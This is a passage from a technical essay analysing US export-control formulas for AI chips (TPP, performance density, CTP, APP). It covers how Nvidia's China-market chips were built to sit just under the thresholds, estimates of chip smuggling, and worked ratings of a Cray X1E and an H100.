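| Advance notice: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, PD from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Too low by 32 | Within the range | No |
| Advance notice: TPP of 1,600 or more, PD from 3.2 to below 5.92 | High enough | Too low | No |

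A 2% increase in speed would have been enough to require advance notice. The disabled circuits also helped, because the density calculation counts the whole die's area, including circuits that don't work. The same performance on a die of 400 square millimetres would have a PD of exactly 5.92, and Nvidia would have needed a licence.

Two smaller chips for the Chinese market, the L20 and L2, fit under other parts of the same rule:

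| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | PD | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | PD of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.23 | TPP of 1,600 |

It is hard to believe that three chips landed this close to three different limits by accident.

Neither TPP nor PD covers memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of the usual 80) and more memory bandwidth (about 4,000 gigabytes per second instead of 3,350). The H20 also kept the H100's full transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer limited transfer rates.

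This made the H20 poor for some AI work but very good for the rest. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025), arithmetic speed limits the first phase and memory limits the second.

Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which occupy 70 gigabytes. Each token requires about two operations per weight, and to generate one the chip has to read all the weights from memory. At theoretical peak speeds, with one request at a time:

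| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Process a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Generate text | 48 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |

The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at processing the prompt but 19% faster at generating the answer. This advantage shrinks when one chip serves many users at once, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per byte. In this example, the H100 would overtake the H20 at around 45 simultaneous requests, ignoring the memory that the conversations take up.

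Training resembles the prompt phase, so it takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100. But generating text has become a larger part of AI work since 2023, which has made the H20 more useful even though the rule hadn't changed. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip with much faster memory, notes that reasoning models may produce thousands of tokens before they reach an answer.

### A gaming card at 4,707

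Nvidia's best gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, was slightly too fast for the exemption for gaming chips, which covered only those with a TPP below 4,800. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, calculate its TPP as 330.3 × 16 = 5,285. (They label the 330.3 as MacTOPS, although it is the data sheet rate, which is twice as high.)

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* lists it with 456 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic, compared with 512 in the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, so at the same clock speed the RTX 4090 D has a TPP of 5,285 × 456 ÷ 512, or about 4,707.

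The card's density is roughly 7.7, well above the limit of 5.92, so Nvidia relied on the exemption. It would have needed a licence to sell the same chip for data centres. Gaming cards work less well in large systems because Nvidia's driver software stops them from exchanging data directly. But Gupta and colleagues report that in 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers for the RTX 4090 that removed this restriction.

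### Memory limits and the cards of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for the H20. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025), the requirement also covered any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or interconnect performance. Officials informed companies directly and did not publish a formula. Press reports put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second, far below the H20's 4,000.

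Nvidia's gaming cards show the change. The RTX 5090 D, launched for China in January 2025, had all the cores and memory of the standard RTX 5090, but Nvidia had slowed its AI arithmetic. The advertised speeds imply a TPP of 4,750, compared with about 6,700 for the original. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model* (2025) described a successor that also had less memory. It kept the same 21,760 cores but had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, on a connection 384 bits wide. With each line carrying 28 billion bits per second, the bandwidth is 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,792 for the standard card, which has 512 lines.

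Nvidia sold the successor, which satisfied the American formula, as the RTX 5090 D v2. In May 2026, according to the industry analyst Peddie, Chinese customs told importers that it would no longer admit the chip.

Nvidia's RTX 6000D, a chip for data centres, replaced the H20's high-bandwidth memory with GDDR, the cheaper and slower type used in graphics cards. It also lacked NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Tom's Hardware reported that purchasing managers were unenthusiastic, partly because smuggled RTX 5090s cost half as much and ran the same AI programs faster by some measures.

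The most important compliant product of late 2026 is the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in September. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that it has 21,760 cores and 84 gigabytes of memory, and draws up to 600 watts. The Chinese launch report, 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), gives its memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, which is 2 gigabytes per second below the reported limit.

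The card's TPP is less certain. According to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, it has the same core configuration as the RTX 5090. At full speed, its TPP would be well above 4,800, and it would require advance notice even though it is not meant for data centres. Nvidia could avoid this by slowing the AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090 D.

Chinese buyers evidently treat the RTX PRO 5500 as more than a workstation card. Weimob, a marketing software company, plans to build a cluster of about 5,000 cards and rent out the capacity it does not need, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). If each card rates just below 4,800, the cluster will have a combined TPP of about 24 million, as much as 1,500 H100s, although its connections will be much slower. That TPP is twice the threshold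 at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to controlled chips in foreign data centres.

Much larger orders may follow. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 3 million cards, of which Nvidia could supply perhaps a tenth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put demand higher and supply lower. In both accounts, a shortage of cards, not the export formula, limits these sales.

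### A search for the best compliant design

Nvidia adapted chips it already had, but a company that designed a chip for the limits from the start might do better. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) tried to estimate how much better. They identified which chip features the limits on TPP, transfer rate and density constrain, then searched a large range of compliant designs for the ones that would run language models fastest. The optimised designs were 4% faster at processing prompts and 27% faster at generating text than a restricted device used as a baseline.

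The gap between the two figures is to be expected from the formula. The TPP limit caps arithmetic performance, so designers can gain little in the phase that depends on it. They can still improve the memory system, which helps the other phase. The H20 had the same strengths, though Nvidia made it by disabling parts of a chip.

A chip needs more silicon to stay under a density limit, which makes it more expensive to produce. At the H100's density, a TPP of 2,400 would fit on about 124 square millimetres, a sixth of the area that a chip with that TPP needs for unrestricted sale to China. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect, which raises the cost further. Engineers normally try to make a chip smaller for a given performance, and Ning (2025), in *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, calls the current regulations counterintuitive by ordinary design standards. Buyers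 bear the added cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip they studied, delivers about five times as much TPP per dollar as the H20.

Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well TPP predicts a chip's performance. Chips with the same TPP can run the same model at very different speeds because their memory and other features differ. When the researchers combined theoretical performance with limits on such features, the spread of results became up to 42.4 times narrower. For example, if chips with equal TPP generated between 15 and 100 tokens per second, a spread 42.4 times narrower would be about 2 tokens per second. The 42.4 figure is their best case and applies to running language models, so the same combination may not predict training performance as closely.

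They also suggest replacing the marketing criterion with architectural limits. Regulators could define a gaming chip by features that make it inherently slow at AI, rather than by how its maker advertises it. This would deal with cards like the RTX PRO 5500 better than the current wording does. But adding terms to the formula would bring back the old problems of unpublished data and outdated assumptions.

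### Whether the limits are futile

Gupta and colleagues argue that limits of this kind cannot work. Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and that matched the best open models then available on several benchmarks. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. It used a design that activates only part of the model for each token, 16-bit arithmetic, and software that splits the model across many chips while keeping them busy. Gupta and colleagues argue that such techniques weaken any hardware limit, and that lowering the limit only prompts manufacturers to release another chip just below it.

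They propose that the government instead identify the harmful uses of AI, keep benchmarks for them up to date, and train models on restricted hardware to see what a foreign developer could achieve. Gordon Bell made a similar case for benchmarks in 1991. Their benchmarks would inform officials about the state of Chinese AI, but an exporter couldn't use them to determine whether a chip needs a licence.

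Tencent showed with Hunyuan-Large that a company can train a strong model on H20s. Although Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, its peak for matrix arithmetic is only 15% of the H100's, so Tencent needed far more chips or far more time than a company with H100s.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) disagree in *Part III* of a study on building verification devices into AI chips. They concede that technical thresholds are always imperfect, but think the October 2023 definition covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling replaced legal avoidance. On software, they argue that better techniques help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so whoever has more computing power should stay ahead.

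Events have weakened the claim about legal avoidance. Nvidia sold the H20 throughout 2024, and the government acted against it in the same month that Aarne and Petrie published. Demand for the RTX PRO 5500 shows that Chinese companies still want chips designed to the limits. The claim holds up better if it is narrowed to arithmetic, which the 2023 definition did restrict. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best data centre chip Nvidia could export under that definition. Chip designers turned instead to memory, which the definition did not cover.

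The part about smuggling looks right. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times as many server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. The two governments count differently, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its first destination, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain without AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public data at about $11 billion in 2026.

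Smuggling on this scale is a failure of enforcement, but it also counts against the futility argument. A rack of B300s sells for $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Few buyers would pay that much or take the legal risk if software could make up for weak chips. The think tank IFP estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity, and noted that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named the chip shortage as their greatest bottleneck.

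Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a lead will last, citing Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution. Their own figures show the lead growing in the short term, with Huawei's production expected to fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. Policy has changed the gap more abruptly than engineering has. When the United States agreed to allow sales of the H200, the TPP gap fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported in November that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and stopped shipping them.

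### Ordinary processors above the limit

A formula can also cover products that nobody meant to control. Before the 2023 rule, Bill Drexel of CNAS said that a limit on computing power alone would be simpler than one that also considered connections, but warned that it could restrict gaming chips. Officials anticipated this problem and wrote an exemption for gaming chips, but not for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software.

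CSET examined more than 900 products and found several CPUs above the limits. Tesla's D1 and three models of the Tachyum Prodigy might need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to require advance notice. CSET doubts that officials intended this. The government's list of the types of chip it wanted to restrict leaves out general-purpose processors, while a separate control it updated at the same time mentions them explicitly.

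CPUs reached the limits because designers added circuits for multiplying matrices. Suppose a server processor runs at 2.9 billion cycles per second and has 64 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle with these circuits.

- Its peak rate is 64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion, or about 380 trillion operations per second.
- Its TPP is 380 × 8, or about 3,040.
- With 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, its PD is about 2.0, so the exporter has to give advance notice.

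But 2.9 billion cycles per second is the boost speed, which the processor reaches under favourable conditions. If its guaranteed base speed is 1.9 billion, the TPP falls to about 1,990 and the PD to 1.3, and no requirement applies. CSET used the boost speed for all cores where it could find one. The government had not told exporters which speed to use, so the same processor could have two ratings, as could happen with processing data rate.

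Manufacturers can easily avoid the controls by disabling a processor's matrix circuits. If the processor in the example can perform only 256 operations per core per cycle without them, its TPP falls to about 380. CSET expects Intel and AMD to do this for China. Intel did something similar for other reasons when it turned off a set of vector instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, at first through microcode and later in the hardware.

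Alibaba's cloud business advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has used Xeons to replace Nvidia chips for some applications. Exempting CPUs from the rule would therefore give Chinese companies more capacity to run AI models and free some of their scarce AI chips for training. CSET weighs this against the effects of restricting CPUs, which would reduce American manufacturers' sales and encourage Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors. China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023.

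## Two processors rated by every formula

This section rates an Nvidia H100 and one processor of the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer. Officials adopted adjusted peak performance (APP) with hardware like the Cray in mind, and total processing performance (TPP) with chips like the H100 in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the Cray's APP. The author calculated the other ratings from published specifications, and an exporter could defend a different answer at several points.

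### The Cray X1E

The processor runs at 1.13 billion cycles per second. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each of its eight vector pipelines finishes one 64-bit multiplication and one 64-bit addition per cycle. That makes 16 results per cycle, or 18.08 billion per second.

- Composite theoretical performance (CTP): the eight adders and eight multipliers are 16 elements of 1,130 MTOPS each. The first counts in full and the other 15 at 75%, so the rating is 1,130 × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = 13,843 MTOPS.
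- APP: the rate is 0.01808 teraflops and the weight for a vector processor is 0.9, so the rating is 0.0163 WT.
- TPP: eight multiply-accumulate steps per cycle make 0.00904 trillion per second, so the rating is 2 × 0.00904 × 64 = 1.16.

Treating all the adders as one element and all the multipliers as another gives a CTP of 15,820. Both figures leave out 32-bit arithmetic. If the processor did 32-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 64-bit, its CTP would be a third higher, but its TPP would be the same.

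### The H100

The dense rates below come from the specifications for the SXM version on Nvidia's product page, after halving the figures that assume sparsity. The CTP column shows each rate multiplied by the word-length factor, before the elements are combined.

| Arithmetic | Dense peak (teraflops) | CTP before combining (million MTOPS) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 20.1 | 4,288 |
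| 16-bit | 989 | 495 | 0 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 825 | 0 | 15,832 |

CTP is highest at 8 bits. The chip has 528 tensor cores, so if each counts as one adder and one multiplier, there are 1,056 elements, each rated at about 0.78 million MTOPS. Under the 75% rule, they combine to 619 million MTOPS. The chip's ordinary arithmetic units would add perhaps a tenth if they could all run at the same time.

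The choice of word length is less certain. The tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers but can keep the running total in 32 bits, and under the Bureau of Export Administration's instructions, the longest operand determines the word length. An exporter who rated the adders at 32 bits would get about 804 million MTOPS. The same question about running totals came up under the 2022 chip rule.

For APP, the main question is whether the H100 is a vector processor, which needs at least eight vector registers holding 64 numbers each. According to Nvidia (2022), the chip groups its threads (parallel strands of a program) in sets of 32. Each register therefore holds 32 numbers, one per thread, which is half of what the definition requires, so the weight is 0.3. The 2006 guide to APP supports this reading. It describes a hypothetical future server with a coprocessor of 64 floating-point engines working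 in parallel, much like a small AI chip, and gives it a weight of 0.3.

If officials classified the H100 as a vector processor, its APP would triple to 60.3 WT. Two chips in one server would then be enough to exceed the current limit of 70 WT, instead of the four needed at 20.1 WT each.

The ratings also depend on the date of the data sheet. When the company announced the H100, it estimated 60 teraflops at 64 bits and 1,000 at 16 bits, and a data sheet from Nvidia (2024) has the same estimates. These estimates give an APP of 18 WT and a TPP of 16,000. The product page's figures give an APP 12% higher and a TPP 1% lower.

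### Why the lead ranges from 1,200 to 45,000

| Measure | Cray X1E processor | H100 | H100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak (teraflops) | 0.01808 | 67 | 3,700 times |
| CTP (MTOPS) | 13,843 | 619 million | 44,700 times |
| APP (WT) | 0.0163 | 20.1 | 1,240 times |
| TPP | 1.16 | 15,824 | 13,700 times |

The H100's peak 64-bit speed is about 3,700 times the Cray's. Under APP, the Cray's weight is three times the H100's, which cuts the lead to about 1,240. TPP has no such weights, so with only 64-bit arithmetic the lead would again be 3,700. But the H100 also gets credit for its 16-bit speed, which multiplies its rating by 3.69 and raises the lead to about 13,700. Together, the absence of weights and the 16-bit credit make the lead under TPP about 11 times (3 × 3.69) the lead under APP.

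The lead is largest under CTP because CTP gives more weight to low-precision operations than TPP does. This is odd, given that officials abandoned CTP partly because it overrated ordinary microprocessors.

The APP lead is right for a weapons simulation if the Cray reaches 90% of its peak and the H100 only 30%. But the H100 appeared sixteen years after officials set the weights, and the 0.3 weight may not be accurate for every program it runs.

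Which of two purchases rates higher can depend on the formula. The largest X1E has 8,192 processors and an APP of 133 WT, nearly twice the current limit for a computer and more than six times the APP of one H100. But its processors' TPPs add up to about 9,500, less than the TPP of one H100.

### Why neither has a meaningful PDR

To calculate a processing data rate (PDR), an exporter needs the time for a single addition, which is hard to define for an instruction that adds many pairs of numbers at once. Suppose that the X1E has 32-bit instructions and 64-bit operands and that every operation takes one cycle.

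| Reading of the rules | PDR (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the parallel pipelines | 75,900 |
| Divide the floating-point times by eight | 87,400 |
| Divide all the times by eight | 607,000 |

The definitions do not determine which of these is correct. The first two are close because fixed-point addition carries 85% of the weight, so most of the features that make the machine a supercomputer have almost no effect on them.

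The H100 is even harder to rate by PDR because its tensor cores multiply whole matrices, with no separate addition to time. Lawrence's objection to rating SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) machines by PDR also applies, since Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the engines in Nvidia's chips as a more flexible descendant of that design. The H100 has 8,448 units for 32-bit integers. An exporter could rate one unit alone or treat them all as processors sharing a memory, and the second figure would be about 6,300 times higher.

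Under either reading, the tensor cores would hardly affect the PDR. If fixed-point and floating-point operations start out equally fast, making the floating-point ones infinitely fast raises the PDR by only 18%. Because of the minimum operand length, an exporter would also have to enter the H100's 8-bit floating-point numbers as 30-bit ones.

### Halving the word length

A designer can often double a unit's speed by halving the length of the numbers. The H100 does this between 16 and 8 bits. If a unit performs S operations per second at 16 bits and 2S at 8 bits, its scores are:

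- TPP: S × 16 = 16S at 16 bits, and 2S × 8 = 16S at 8 bits.
- CTP: S × 1/2 = 0.50S at 16 bits, and 2S × 5/12 = 0.83S at 8 bits.
- APP: zero at both lengths.

The next table extends this to other lengths, for a unit whose speed doubles each time the length is halved. Each score is relative to the same unit's score at 64 bits.

| Word length (bits) | Speed | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
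| 32 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The CTP column rises because the word-length factor includes a constant 1/3. An operation therefore counts for at least a third of a 64-bit one, however short the numbers get, while the number of operations doubles each time the length halves. TPP has no constant term, so the shorter length and the doubled number of operations cancel exactly. The 4-bit row now describes real chips, as Nvidia's have supported 4-bit formats since 2024. Under CTP, such a format would have given a chip a rating 80% higher than its 8-bit rating.

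A processor with the same TPP at two bit lengths can be more useful at one than at the other. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has no 8-bit floating-point mode and reaches 312 teraflops at 16 bits. The H100 can switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a model to the next. Its TPP is 3.2 times the A100's, but a developer whose model tolerates 8 bits throughout gets up to 6.3 times the A100's speed, so TPP understates the improvement by about half.

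### Four choices compared

| | PDR | CTP | APP | TPP and performance density (PD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for short word lengths | Shortest length counts, with a minimum of 16 or 30 bits | A 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 64-bit one | None below 64 bits | A 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one |
| Combining processors | 75% for each extra processor on a shared memory, otherwise separate | 75% or less for each extra element, ordinary networks excluded | Full sum, ordinary networks excluded | Full sum on a chip or board, and across linked data centres for remote access |
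| Memory and communication | Allowance for small caches in some national rules | Slow connections can lower the rating | Not measured, apart from the weights of 0.9 and 0.3 | Not in either formula |
| Chip area | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | PD divides TPP by area |

How a formula treats short numbers depends most directly on what officials fear. With CTP they tried to cover simulation and codebreaking on one scale, so operations on numbers of every length had to add to the score. With APP they narrowed their concern to work that needs 64-bit precision. By 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), they also worried about AI that would improve the speed and accuracy of Chinese military decisions, and AI can use much shorter numbers. The choice of which lengths to count has mattered more with each generation of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed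 of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. Over a decade, that is a 127-fold increase at 16 bits and a 6-fold to 29-fold increase at 64 bits. Tracking only APP would therefore miss most of the growth in AI capacity, while tracking only TPP would overestimate the growth in capacity for weapons simulations.

When officials exclude ordinary networks, they assume that dangerous programs need constant communication between processors. That is reasonable for some simulations, but it gives strange results for AI. A server with three H100s has an APP of 60.3 WT, and a thousand such servers on a standard network have the same rating. Their aggregate TPP is 47 million, about four times the threshold in the 2026 rule on remote access. Officials who add up TPP in full assume the opposite, that the work divides almost perfectly.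 CTP was a compromise, and its value for modern hardware would depend on how the rules define "shared" memory. Eight H100s joined by NVLink have a common address space, which may or may not meet that definition. If it does, their combined CTP is 2.6 times as high as if it doesn't.

Leaving out memory makes sense if the programs regulators fear do a great deal of arithmetic on each number they fetch. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. To reach its 16-bit peak, it has to perform about 590 operations per number, far more than it does when generating text for a single user. Memory bandwidth has also doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or roughly eightfold per decade, so peak speed has become a worse predictor of how fast memory-dependent programs run. CTP included connection speed but capped it at 20 megabytes per second, and the H100's links are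 45,000 times as fast. The bureau's old objection that memory and network terms need unpublished data is weaker for AI chips, since Nvidia lists both figures on the H100's data sheet.

Chip area has no effect on what a buyer can compute, so officials had no reason to consider it under the older metrics. If Nvidia spread the H100's circuits over twice as much silicon without changing their speed, the PD would fall from 19.4 to 9.7 and programs would run as before. Officials added area in 2023 because, as Export Compliance Daily reported, chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The assumption is that a buyer will combine many weaker chips, and that forcing makers to use more silicon for the same performance will make this too expensive. The X1E has no PD because its chips predate the commercial use of non-planar transistors.
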